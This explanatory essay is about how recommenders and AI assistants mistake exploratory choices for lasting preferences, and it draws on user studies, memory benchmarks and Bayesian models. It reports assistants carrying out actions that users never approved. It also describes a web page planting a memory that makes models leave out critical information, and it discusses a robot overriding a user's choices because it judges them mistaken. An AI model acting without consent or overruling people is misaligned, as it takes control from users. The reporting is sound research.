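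Two groups read the same 50 strips in different orders. One group of 40 people rotated through the five series, while the other group of 38 read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Those who rotated gave higher average ratings to the liberal strips (by 0.57 points), the conservative ones (0.45) and the family ones (0.29), although the averages should have matched if enjoyment were fixed. The differences for the other two series were not significant.

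Liu and colleagues then separated people who read comics every day from those who read them less often. Daily readers gave ratings 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when each series came in a block, while less frequent readers gave ratings 0.6 to 1.5 points higher when the series rotated. They suggest that less frequent readers may like variety because they are still exploring their interests, or that the two groups may get bored at different rates.

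The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody in either group chose what to read. The split between daily and light readers is also uncertain, since each comparison involves about 20 people on each side and the published margins of error come from resampling individual ratings, not people. All five series moved in one direction among daily readers and in the opposite direction among light readers, but a few unusually generous raters in the right groups could also have produced that pattern.

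At the end of the study, participants also saw three strips they had read and had to recall whether they had rated each one 5 or higher. Depending on the group, they were right 58 to 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They were right at least 90 percent of the time about whether they had read a strip at all. The user in Yao and colleagues' model keeps an exact average of every past experience. Real people seem to remember what they read much better than how much they liked it, so they may learn their tastes more slowly than the model assumes.

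### The first tracks in a new genre

Streaming records give some evidence of how people explore unfamiliar music. Moscati and colleagues studied 4,070 users of the music service Deezer during 2022. They sorted tracks into 128 clusters, roughly corresponding to genres, based on which tracks users put in the same playlists. They used each person's first six months to establish what that person already knew, then looked at the first tracks the person played from any new cluster.

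People tended to start with hits. The first track scored about 26 percent higher on popularity than the average for its cluster. The score is a logarithm of the number of plays, so if an average track had 10,000 plays, a track scoring 26 percent higher would have about 110,000. First tracks were also less typical of the cluster than average. Later choices were less popular and more typical, and the fitted trend crossed the cluster's average at about the fourth track.

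A recommender that treats someone's first few plays in an unfamiliar genre as a fair sample of their taste could conclude that they like crossover hits, when they may have been using a well-known song to find out about the genre. But listening records don't show why people played a song, and a hit is also the track a listener is most likely to come across by accident. Some of the "new" music may have been familiar from earlier years or other services.

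The study also leaves out much of the evidence most relevant here. Moscati and colleagues wanted tracks that people had got to know, so they dropped any track a person had played only once. That removes the cases in which someone played a song, learned that they didn't like it and never went back.

Asking people how adventurous they are doesn't help much either. Those who said they were interested in unfamiliar styles discovered more clusters the following week, but the correlation was only 0.06, so their answers accounted for less than half a percent of the variation.

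### People who expect to be misread

Many people know that one click can bring more of the same, and they choose what to click with that in mind. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports an online survey about TikTok in which nearly 60 percent of respondents said they deliberately acted to shape their feeds. Some pressed "like" on videos they didn't enjoy, to get more of that type. One person interested in hiking followed no hiking accounts, to hide that interest from TikTok.

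Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) measured such behaviour directly in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They gave 750 people a music player that worked the same way for everyone, but told some that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group pressed like or dislike an average of 11.7 times per session, compared with 6.4 in the second. They also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These participants pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times than the rest and skipped three more songs within five seconds of starting them.

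People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently because they were sorting through the music to train the player. Their clicks were partly messages to the system, but a preference learner would probably mistake the extra likes for extra enjoyment. Such a click differs from a trial choice because the person may already know whether they like the song.

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they did this on their own accounts. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and it classified about 47 percent as a clear yes. That figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Participants described using private browsing, keeping separate accounts, and avoiding the like button on a song for fear of a feed full of similar artists. One explained, "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow".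 In an earlier interview study, *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), a shopper without a cat was wary of searching for cat food for a friend.

Haupt and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out who loses most from this. In their model, people first choose what to watch while the system learns their preferences, and the system then bases its recommendations on what it has learned. Suppose most people watch 80 percent of the comedy videos they see, and a minority of folk music fans would naturally watch 60 percent. The odds that someone belongs to the majority rise by a third with each comedy video they watch and halve with each one they skip. A folk fan who wants to be shown folk music later therefore has a reason to skip comedy they would have enjoyed. In the model, this can leave people worse off even though the system's objective is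 identical to theirs.

When people avoid trial clicks, a preference learner gets a record with fewer misleading choices, but those people also find out less about their own tastes. A viewer who won't try a musical for fear of a feed full of them may never learn that they like musicals, and their record will look like that of someone who doesn't. Neither Haupt and colleagues nor Cen and colleagues measured how many trials people give up for this reason, so their studies don't show whether avoidance makes the record more accurate overall.

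Haupt and colleagues propose an "automatic incognito mode", in which people could watch something while signalling that it shouldn't affect their recommendations. Listeners can do something similar manually with controls that exclude a track from their profile. These tools suit trial and curiosity-driven choices, because the person usually knows they are only exploring. They do little for learning mistakes, because somebody with a false belief about an option has no reason to mark their choices as misleading. Resetting a whole feed removes old mistakes, but it also discards the good evidence, and the system then has to learn from a new set of early clicks.

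### Raters who are still learning

Language models also learn from human choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a method similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning has made these models better at following instructions. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a program predicts which answers people will prefer by fitting the Boltzmann formula to the raters' choices.

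A rater may still be learning what makes a good answer. Suppose that in the first 300 of 1,000 comparisons, a rater chooses the longer answer 70 percent of the time because it looks more thorough. The rater then notices that the longer answers contain more mistakes, and chooses them only 30 percent of the time in the remaining 700. The rater has chosen the longer answer 420 times in total, so the formula gives a preference for shorter answers of $\ln(580/420)$, or about 0.32 with $\beta=1$. The later choices alone would give 0.85, so including the early ones understates the rater's later preference by more than half.

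A few practice comparisons would help if raters learned quickly, as Giles and Chan's simulations suggest for learners in general. But raters might also become tired or careless, which would make their later choices less reliable than their earlier ones. The comics experiment shows that ratings can depend on the order in which people see things, even within half an hour. Its participants were rating their own enjoyment, though, so it doesn't show how people learn to judge answers for accuracy. Finding that out would require a study that follows raters from their first comparison and checks their choices against a reliable standard.

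### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant with long-term memory stores statements about the user and reads them in later conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may save memories after each message, and Claude at the end of a session. The simplest systems give the model the whole list with every new question.

An assistant's written memories can worsen the mistake of treating exploration as a settled preference. A recommender stores a click as one among thousands, and later clicks can outweigh it. An assistant that answers one question about giant squid may store the sentence "the user is interested in marine biology" without recording that it is based on a single question. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that inferring preferences from people who are still learning will become a more pressing problem as assistants become more personal.

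Researchers have begun to count errors of this type. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, treats it as a mistake when a system records a liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food. *MemBubble* (2026) selects clear and stable preferences from memories of real conversations, discarding passing moods and preferences that applied only to one task, such as a translation. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion complained that it treated them as introverted in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another had often confided in the companion, which wrongly concluded that this user wanted a listener more than advice.

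Some tests reward assistants for inferring lasting traits from single requests. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses requests written so that a perceptive reader can infer a lasting fact or preference. In one example, a person asks for snacks with less effect on blood sugar and mentions that their mother takes metformin, and the assistant should infer a family history of diabetes. That inference is sensible, but training an assistant to do well on such requests would give it no practice in recognising questions that reveal nothing lasting.

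An AI assistant can remember a gift correctly and still give a doubtful recommendation. In one test from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user says they have got into jasmine tea, later mentions buying some as a birthday gift for their sister, and then asks what to buy for themselves. The test counts jasmine tea as a wrong answer. All ten memories from each of two models correctly recorded the gift, but none of Qwen's ten answers and only one of DeepSeek's ten passed. However, the user had earlier said they liked the tea, so suggesting it was reasonable, and the result is weak evidence of how often assistants mistake a gift for the buyer's own taste.

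Models also give too much attention to memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that they gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant stops returning to a preference it has already used several times. Someone who asked about squid once could get squid examples in answers on other subjects, and might discuss them out of politeness. The assistant could then store that conversation as further evidence of the interest, which would create the same feedback loop as in a recommender system.

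*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference can lead a model to leave critical information out of its answers, usually with no sign that anything is missing. This happened whether the user stated the preference, the model inferred it or a web page planted it. After a preference was planted, two models chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80 to 95 percent of answers to questions that depended on the user's own values, compared with none when their memory was neutral. Someone who asked for a short answer one day because they were in a hurry might miss warnings for months without knowing it, since they would not see the fuller answers that could reveal the mistake.

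One possible fix is to record how preferences change. *TransMem* (2026) stores each update as a separate record, so an assistant can detect when an older preference no longer holds. This works when tastes really change. But if the person was only trying something out, there was no preference to update, and they may never tell the assistant that the trial is over.

These tests cover gifts, passing moods, planted preferences and outdated tastes. They provide good evidence that assistants store and use claims about people too freely. They don't measure how often an assistant mistakes a trial choice for a lasting preference. Measuring that would require conversations in which the researchers knew why each person was asking.

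### When the assistant can act

A wrong recommendation usually wastes a moment of the user's attention. A mistake does more harm if an assistant can send messages, buy things or change a calendar. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such assistants distinguish what a user has agreed to from what the assistant merely suggested. In one example, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking with the user. One user accepts, and another changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and check with the second.

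Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and used them to test four language models with several memory systems. An assistant passed a pair only if it acted for the user who had accepted and asked the one who hadn't. No combination of model and memory system passed more than 23 percent of pairs. Even with the full conversation history, Qwen passed only 14 percent of pairs and DeepSeek 7 percent.

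An assistant can score low for reasons other than acting without permission, such as asking about something the user had already agreed to. With one memory system, Qwen carried out 26 percent of the proposals users had ignored, so many of its failures must have been of other kinds. But when the researchers added the text of its proposals to its memory, it carried out 53 percent of the ignored ones. Adding whether the user had accepted each proposal raised the share of pairs Qwen passed from 9 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's from 7 to 41 percent. A layer Chen and colleagues built to record acceptance, and to check that record before the assistant does anything consequential, improved every system they tried it on.

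In these scenarios, the assistant misreads the user's silence. An agent that misreads a trial choice could do similar damage, even with the user's permission to act. Suppose the diner has authorised an agent to book whichever restaurant it thinks the diner would like better. After one week at B and nine at A, the learner model gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A. The agent should then book A without asking only if the harm from a wrong booking would be less than three times the benefit from a right one. The settled-chooser model gives odds of 17 billion to 1, so an agent using it would hardly ever ask. If the diner goes along with the booking, the meal at A also enters the record as the diner's choice for the eleventh week.

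## Telling exploration apart from preference

When a friend orders a dish they have never tried, most people wait to hear what the friend thinks of it before concluding that it is a favourite. A preference learner that also allowed for the possibility of exploration would avoid much of the error, which is a reason to study how people do it.

### How people recognise exploration

*Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports that four- and five-year-olds consider a chooser's experience when they interpret a choice. In one experiment, 16 children met two puppets and two unfamiliar fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet had tasted both fruits and the other had tasted neither. Both picked the same fruit, and after a bite one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!" A child who took every choice as a sign of liking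 would have had to guess which puppet said "Yum!", but all 16 thought it was the experienced one.

The children could also infer from the puppets' behavior which one was new to the fruits. When the experimenter didn't say which puppet was new, 24 of 32 children picked the one who said "Yuck!" In another version neither puppet said anything, but one switched to the other fruit after a bite, and 13 of 16 children picked that one as the newcomer. This version is the closest to a preference learner's position, because a list of purchases shows when a customer switched but not whether they were pleased. The diner who eats at B once and then moves to A has switched in the same way.

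Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain the results by supposing that children assume other people choose whatever has the highest expected reward minus expected cost. A puppet that has never eaten a rambutan can only guess the reward, so its choice reveals that guess. They point out that computational models of how people infer each other's mental states covered beliefs about the world, such as where the biscuits are, but not people's beliefs about their own tastes.

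Adults can recognise information-seeking from movement alone. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed people shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same player and judged which was which. They were right 76 percent of the time in the first experiment, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 64 percent of the time when the box held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds, so that differences in the contents couldn't reveal the answer.

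Those observers knew that the players wanted information and had to work out which information. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Learning or doing?*, tested whether observers could tell learning from doing, which matters more here. They made 216 videos in which people shook a box either to learn something about its contents or to do something to them, such as shuffling them. A hundred observers could tell the two apart, even without knowing the players' specific tasks. *Learning looks different from doing* reports that when observers named the wrong task, they tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, or one kind of doing with another.

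These results don't transfer easily to a purchase record. An observer watching someone shake a box has several seconds of movement to interpret, but a restaurant order is a single line in a log. The signal was fairly weak even in the videos, since a judgement that is right 64 percent of the time should move even odds only to about 1.8 to 1. Each player also had one goal, set by the experimenter, while a person visiting a new restaurant may want both to learn about it and to have dinner.

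### Models that allow for ignorance

A program can make a similar allowance if its model of the person includes what the person doesn't know. Evans and colleagues' model describes a person by their values, their beliefs, how easily they give in to temptation and how often they make mistakes. For each combination of these, the program calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable that combination is given the behaviour.

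In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks to a doughnut shop even though another branch of the same chain is slightly nearer to where they started. The settled-chooser model allows two explanations: the person prefers the farther branch, or they made a mistake. Evans and colleagues' model allows two more. The person may not know that the nearer branch is open, or they may have set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. Thirty-one people saw the same route and wrote their own explanations, most of which fell into these categories. The three most likely explanations were the same for the people and the model, and in both cases ignorance and a preference for the farther branch ranked above temptation.

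A simplified calculation, leaving out temptation, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose half of all customers prefer the farther branch, and 30 percent of customers, whatever their preference, don't know about the nearer one. Customers go to the branch they like best, among those they know about, 95 percent of the time. After one visit to the farther branch, the odds that the customer prefers it are

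$$\frac{0.95}{0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.95}\approx 3$$

or 3 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for an observer who assumes that everybody knows about both. After ten visits, the second observer's odds are about 6 trillion to 1, while those of the first have risen only to 3.3 to 1. They can never go higher than $1/0.3$, because a customer who doesn't know about the nearer branch would make the same ten visits whichever branch they would have preferred.

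The limit on the observer's confidence is therefore one divided by the probability that the customer doesn't know. The ten visits provide almost no evidence about that probability, so the observer has to estimate it from another source, such as a survey or a record of which shops came up in the customer's searches.

Evans and colleagues also tested whether people judge preferences by counting choices. Fifty people saw three trips by one person. Two ended at the doughnut shop, and one ended at the café after a longer route that avoided passing the doughnut shop. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants agreed. With so few participants, 54 percent can't be distinguished from an even split, but most should have said doughnuts if they were simply counting choices.

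That test was about temptation, not ignorance. None of these experiments had a known correct answer, because the person in the drawings didn't exist. The model's inferences are much like people's, which is encouraging, but people may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

Applying such a model to real choices is harder. Lawrence Chan, first author of the 2019 paper on the assistive bandit, stands by its main point in a later review, that a robot should allow for human learning. But Chan worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and notes that the paper offered no practical way to put human learning into a preference learner, because it left that problem to a neural network trained on simulated people. Chan finds explicit models of human learning hard to build and thinks even a small test with real people would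 have made the paper much stronger.

### Cheaper remedies

A designer who can't model how people learn could take the simpler approach of letting them practise before recording their choices, which the simulations by Giles and Chan support. This suits a person demonstrating a task to a robot, or a rater comparing answers, because the designer decides when recording starts. It suits a restaurant app less well because practice never ends, since even a customer of ten years is new to a restaurant that opened last week.

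Another option is to give early choices less weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann formula could describe exploration if $\beta$ grew over time. If one of two restaurants is better by $\Delta$, each choice of a restaurant multiplies the odds that it is the better one by $e^{\beta_t\Delta}$, where $\beta_t$ is $\beta$ at time $t$. If $\beta_t$ starts near zero, the first choices barely change the odds. This works well for someone who tries three restaurants in their first three weeks and then settles on the one they like best, because only their early choices are misleading.

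Giving early choices less weight fails for the diner who had one bad meal at B and has eaten at A ever since. Dropping the first week leaves nine visits to A and removes the only visit to B, along with the only evidence that the diner tried B just once. Under the settled-chooser model, the odds in favour of A rise from 17 billion to 1 to about 320 billion to 1. The mistake is in the later choices, which all depend on that one meal, and the remedy gives them more weight. The remedy therefore helps only if people eventually settle on the right option.

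A designer could instead make the system less confident overall by counting each choice as a fraction of one. If each of the diner's choices counted as about a twentieth, the settled-chooser model would give the correct odds of 3 to 1 after ten weeks. But the odds would keep growing, reaching 700,000 to 1 after another ninety weeks at A.

Keeping both models and using the record to weigh them works better. Suppose the preference learner starts out 99 percent sure that the diner is a settled chooser with a slip rate of 5 percent, and assigns the learner model only 1 percent. A settled chooser who prefers A would produce the ten-week record about 3 percent of the time, because the one visit to B has to be a slip. A learner for whom B is better would produce it 25 percent of the time, because that requires only a disappointing first meal. The combined odds in favour of A are then about 15 to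 1, instead of 17 billion to 1. If the two models start out equally likely, the odds are 3.1 to 1.

With the mixture, the designer doesn't need to know which kind of person the diner is. The learner model has to fit roughly, though the simulations suggest that even a partly wrong one can be much better than none. But if the starting odds are even, the system stays unsure about every regular at A who went to B once, including those who know both restaurants well.

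Asking the diner how many times they have been to B and how the meals were could resolve this. Asking which restaurant they prefer would add nothing, because a diner who wrongly gave up on B will honestly say A, and the learner model had already inferred that they believe this. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a related approach with a robot that starts with an uncertain estimate of how much one feature of a task matters, such as a laptop or a person nearby. The robot asks people ten questions about which movements they prefer, updating its estimate after every answer and adapting the next question to it. Some questions come with an explanation to guide the person's answer.

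The best remedy for a learning mistake is more experience. Suppose the app offers the diner a free meal at B. Under the learner model, the chance of a pleasant meal is one third at B and one half at A, so a diner who accepts gives up a sixth of a pleasant meal on average. If the meal disappoints, the odds in favour of A rise from 3:1 to 7:1, and if it pleases, they fall to 1:1. Some diners gave up on B although it would please them 80 percent of the time. Of these, 80 percent will enjoy the free meal and start going to B again, and three quarters of those who return will never leave. One free meal therefore permanently corrects 60 percent of these mistakes. The robot with reserved rounds, described earlier, corrects mistakes in the same way.

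Recommenders can explore by including some unfamiliar items. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) examined when such lists are more appealing, using a language model as the judge. When the system had only 10 past interactions to work from, the judge preferred the lists without exploration 52 to 62 percent of the time, depending on their length. With 50 past interactions, it preferred the exploratory lists 61 to 73 percent of the time. If real users agree, exploratory suggestions would be most welcome to people with long records, including some who settled on the wrong thing long ago. But a language model can't discover a new taste by trying the items, so this is weak evidence about what people would gain.

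### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these remedies depend on assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer wants to find $R$ but sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$.

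Any behaviour is compatible with any values. A planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$ fits the behaviour perfectly whatever $R$ is. A regular at restaurant A might like A and choose well, have no preferences and go there mechanically, or hate A and tend to pick whatever they like least. Observing them in every restaurant in the world would not rule out any of these explanations.

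An observer who prefers the simplest explanation may still be unable to rule out absurd ones like the last two. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. But some very bad explanations are hardly any longer than that program. One such explanation takes the program and adds a line that gives the person one point for doing whatever they do, which makes them perfectly rational and all their mistakes intended.

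If a planner $p$ and values $R$ fit the behaviour, then so do the values $-R$ with a planner that flips the sign of its values before applying $p$. The two explanations are almost equally simple but imply opposite preferences.

A sensible explanation, by contrast, is probably long, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and under what conditions. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't show which part of a choice is bias and which is taste, so the explanation has to add that information. They conjecture that sensible explanations are long, and support this with argument. They prove the rest, assuming a reasonable programming language.

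Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, are about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

With a few ordinary assumptions, evidence can help answer the restaurant question, which would otherwise be unanswerable. If people usually return to a place after a good meal and don't seek out what they dislike, the observer can rule out the perverse diner and the mechanical one. That leaves a diner who likes A better and one who would have liked B but had a bad first meal there. The observer still can't tell which diner they are watching, but another meal at B would provide some evidence.

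Reddy and colleagues ran into a small version of the same problem when they inferred people's beliefs about a game's controls. With only one task to watch, they could explain any behaviour by supposing the person expected every move to lead straight to the goal. They got around this by watching several tasks with different goals and assuming that people's beliefs about the controls were not too far from reality. Both changes made the inferred beliefs more accurate.

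Observers can also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. She calls in both cases, but relies on the cards in the first and on Bob's behaviour in the second. An app might similarly record whether the diner looked at B's menu before booking A. Such clues still need interpretation, since the diner could have been interested in B or just checking that it was as bad as they remembered.

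However, people share only some of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A preference learner with its designer's assumptions will therefore work best for people who resemble the designer.

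### When exploring is what the person likes

Some people try new restaurants because they enjoy the novelty. One could object that a preference learner would be right about them, because their choices reveal exactly what they like.

Their choices do reveal a preference, but the preference learner attaches it to the wrong thing. The appeal of picking restaurant $i$ today can have three parts:

$$\text{appeal}_i=v_i+N_i+G_i$$

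Here $v_i$ is how much the person expects to like the restaurant itself, $N_i$ is the pleasure of going somewhere new, and $G_i$ is the gain from trial, as in the model of detergent shoppers. The settled-chooser model has only $v_i$, so it counts the other two as liking for the restaurant. Someone who loves novelty then appears to love B, and the app sends them back to B, where they have already been.

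The three motives lead to different choices in other situations:

| Reason for a first visit to B | After a good meal at B | If it were their last night in town | When restaurant C opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to like B best | Comes back | Would still go to B | Mostly stays with B |
| Wants to find out how good B is | Comes back | Would go to A instead | Tries C if it might be better |
| Enjoys somewhere new | Tries somewhere else | Would still go to B | Goes to C |

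People mix these motives, and someone who has tired of B may look like someone who loves novelty, but the order of choices can still help tell them apart. Suppose a viewer watches eight films in four genres, covering every genre in the first four films and again in the last four. Someone who liked the genres equally and picked at random would produce this pattern 0.9 percent of the time, while someone who rotated through them would produce it every time, so the pattern is over 100 times as likely under rotation. The settled-chooser model can't be used to distinguish the two because it includes only the totals, which are equal.

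People seem to treat a wish for variety as a separate explanation. In another of Evans and colleagues' experiments, participants first saw somebody go straight to the vegetarian café twice. On the next trip, the person either ended up at the doughnut shop or took a long way round to the café. Participants rated several explanations, including a wish for variety and a liking for doughnuts or a long walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest in the first case and avoiding it highest in the second.

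Curiosity makes the same objection stronger. Wanting to know how giant squid mate could be called a preference, but a single article satisfies it. A recommender that treats the click as a liking for squid will offer more articles about squid. It would make a better guess if it treated the click as a liking for strange facts about animals, in which case it might offer an article on how eels breed.

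### Mistaking a taste for a phase

A system that allows for exploration can make the opposite error and dismiss a real preference. Someone who grew up in the town and knows both restaurants well might go to B once for a friend's birthday, then to A for the next nine weeks because they like A much better. Their record matches that of the diner who gave up on B too soon. The settled-chooser model is correct here, while the learner model gives odds of 3 to 1, which never rise. An app that relies on the learner model alone would keep suggesting B for years.

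In Giles and Chan's simulations of this error, the preference learner's inferences from single trips were worst early on, when it treated skilled behaviour as a beginner's. They improved later because, by then, the imagined learner would have become skilled too. Both errors may therefore affect new users most, though for different reasons.

People could make this error by assuming that anyone who doesn't know the options must choose wrongly. Some psychologists have suggested that young children reason this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compared this idea with their own account, in which children expect an inexperienced person only to be more likely to choose badly. Their account explained the children's answers at least 12 times as well. A beginner's first choice is often right, especially if they had good advice or the options were similar.

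Sometimes ignorance makes a choice more informative. In one version of the puppet experiment, both puppets chose a tomato over corn that was at the top of a long flight of stairs, but only one puppet knew about the stairs. That puppet might have preferred corn and picked the tomato to avoid the climb, whereas the other had no such reason and must have wanted the tomato. Adults judged that the puppet who didn't know about the stairs liked tomatoes more, though the children's answers were close to chance. A system that automatically discounted the less informed choice would have given less weight to the better evidence.

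Mistaking a real preference for exploration can also cause lasting harm. Suppose a teenager spends a month asking an assistant about astronomy, and the assistant treats this as passing curiosity and never mentions the subject again. The teenager may lose interest partly for lack of encouragement, and the record would then make the interest look like a phase. People can also be right about their own tastes long before the record has enough evidence to prove it.

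An assistant that can act for people might override a preference, which is worse than ignoring it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, because it could satisfy those preferences better than the person's own choices do. A system that explains choices as mistakes has a similar reason to overrule them. If it wrongly concludes that the diner would be happier at B, it might book B whenever the diner asks for A. An app that only suggests B leaves the diner free to refuse, and a diner who knows both restaurants loses only a moment's attention.
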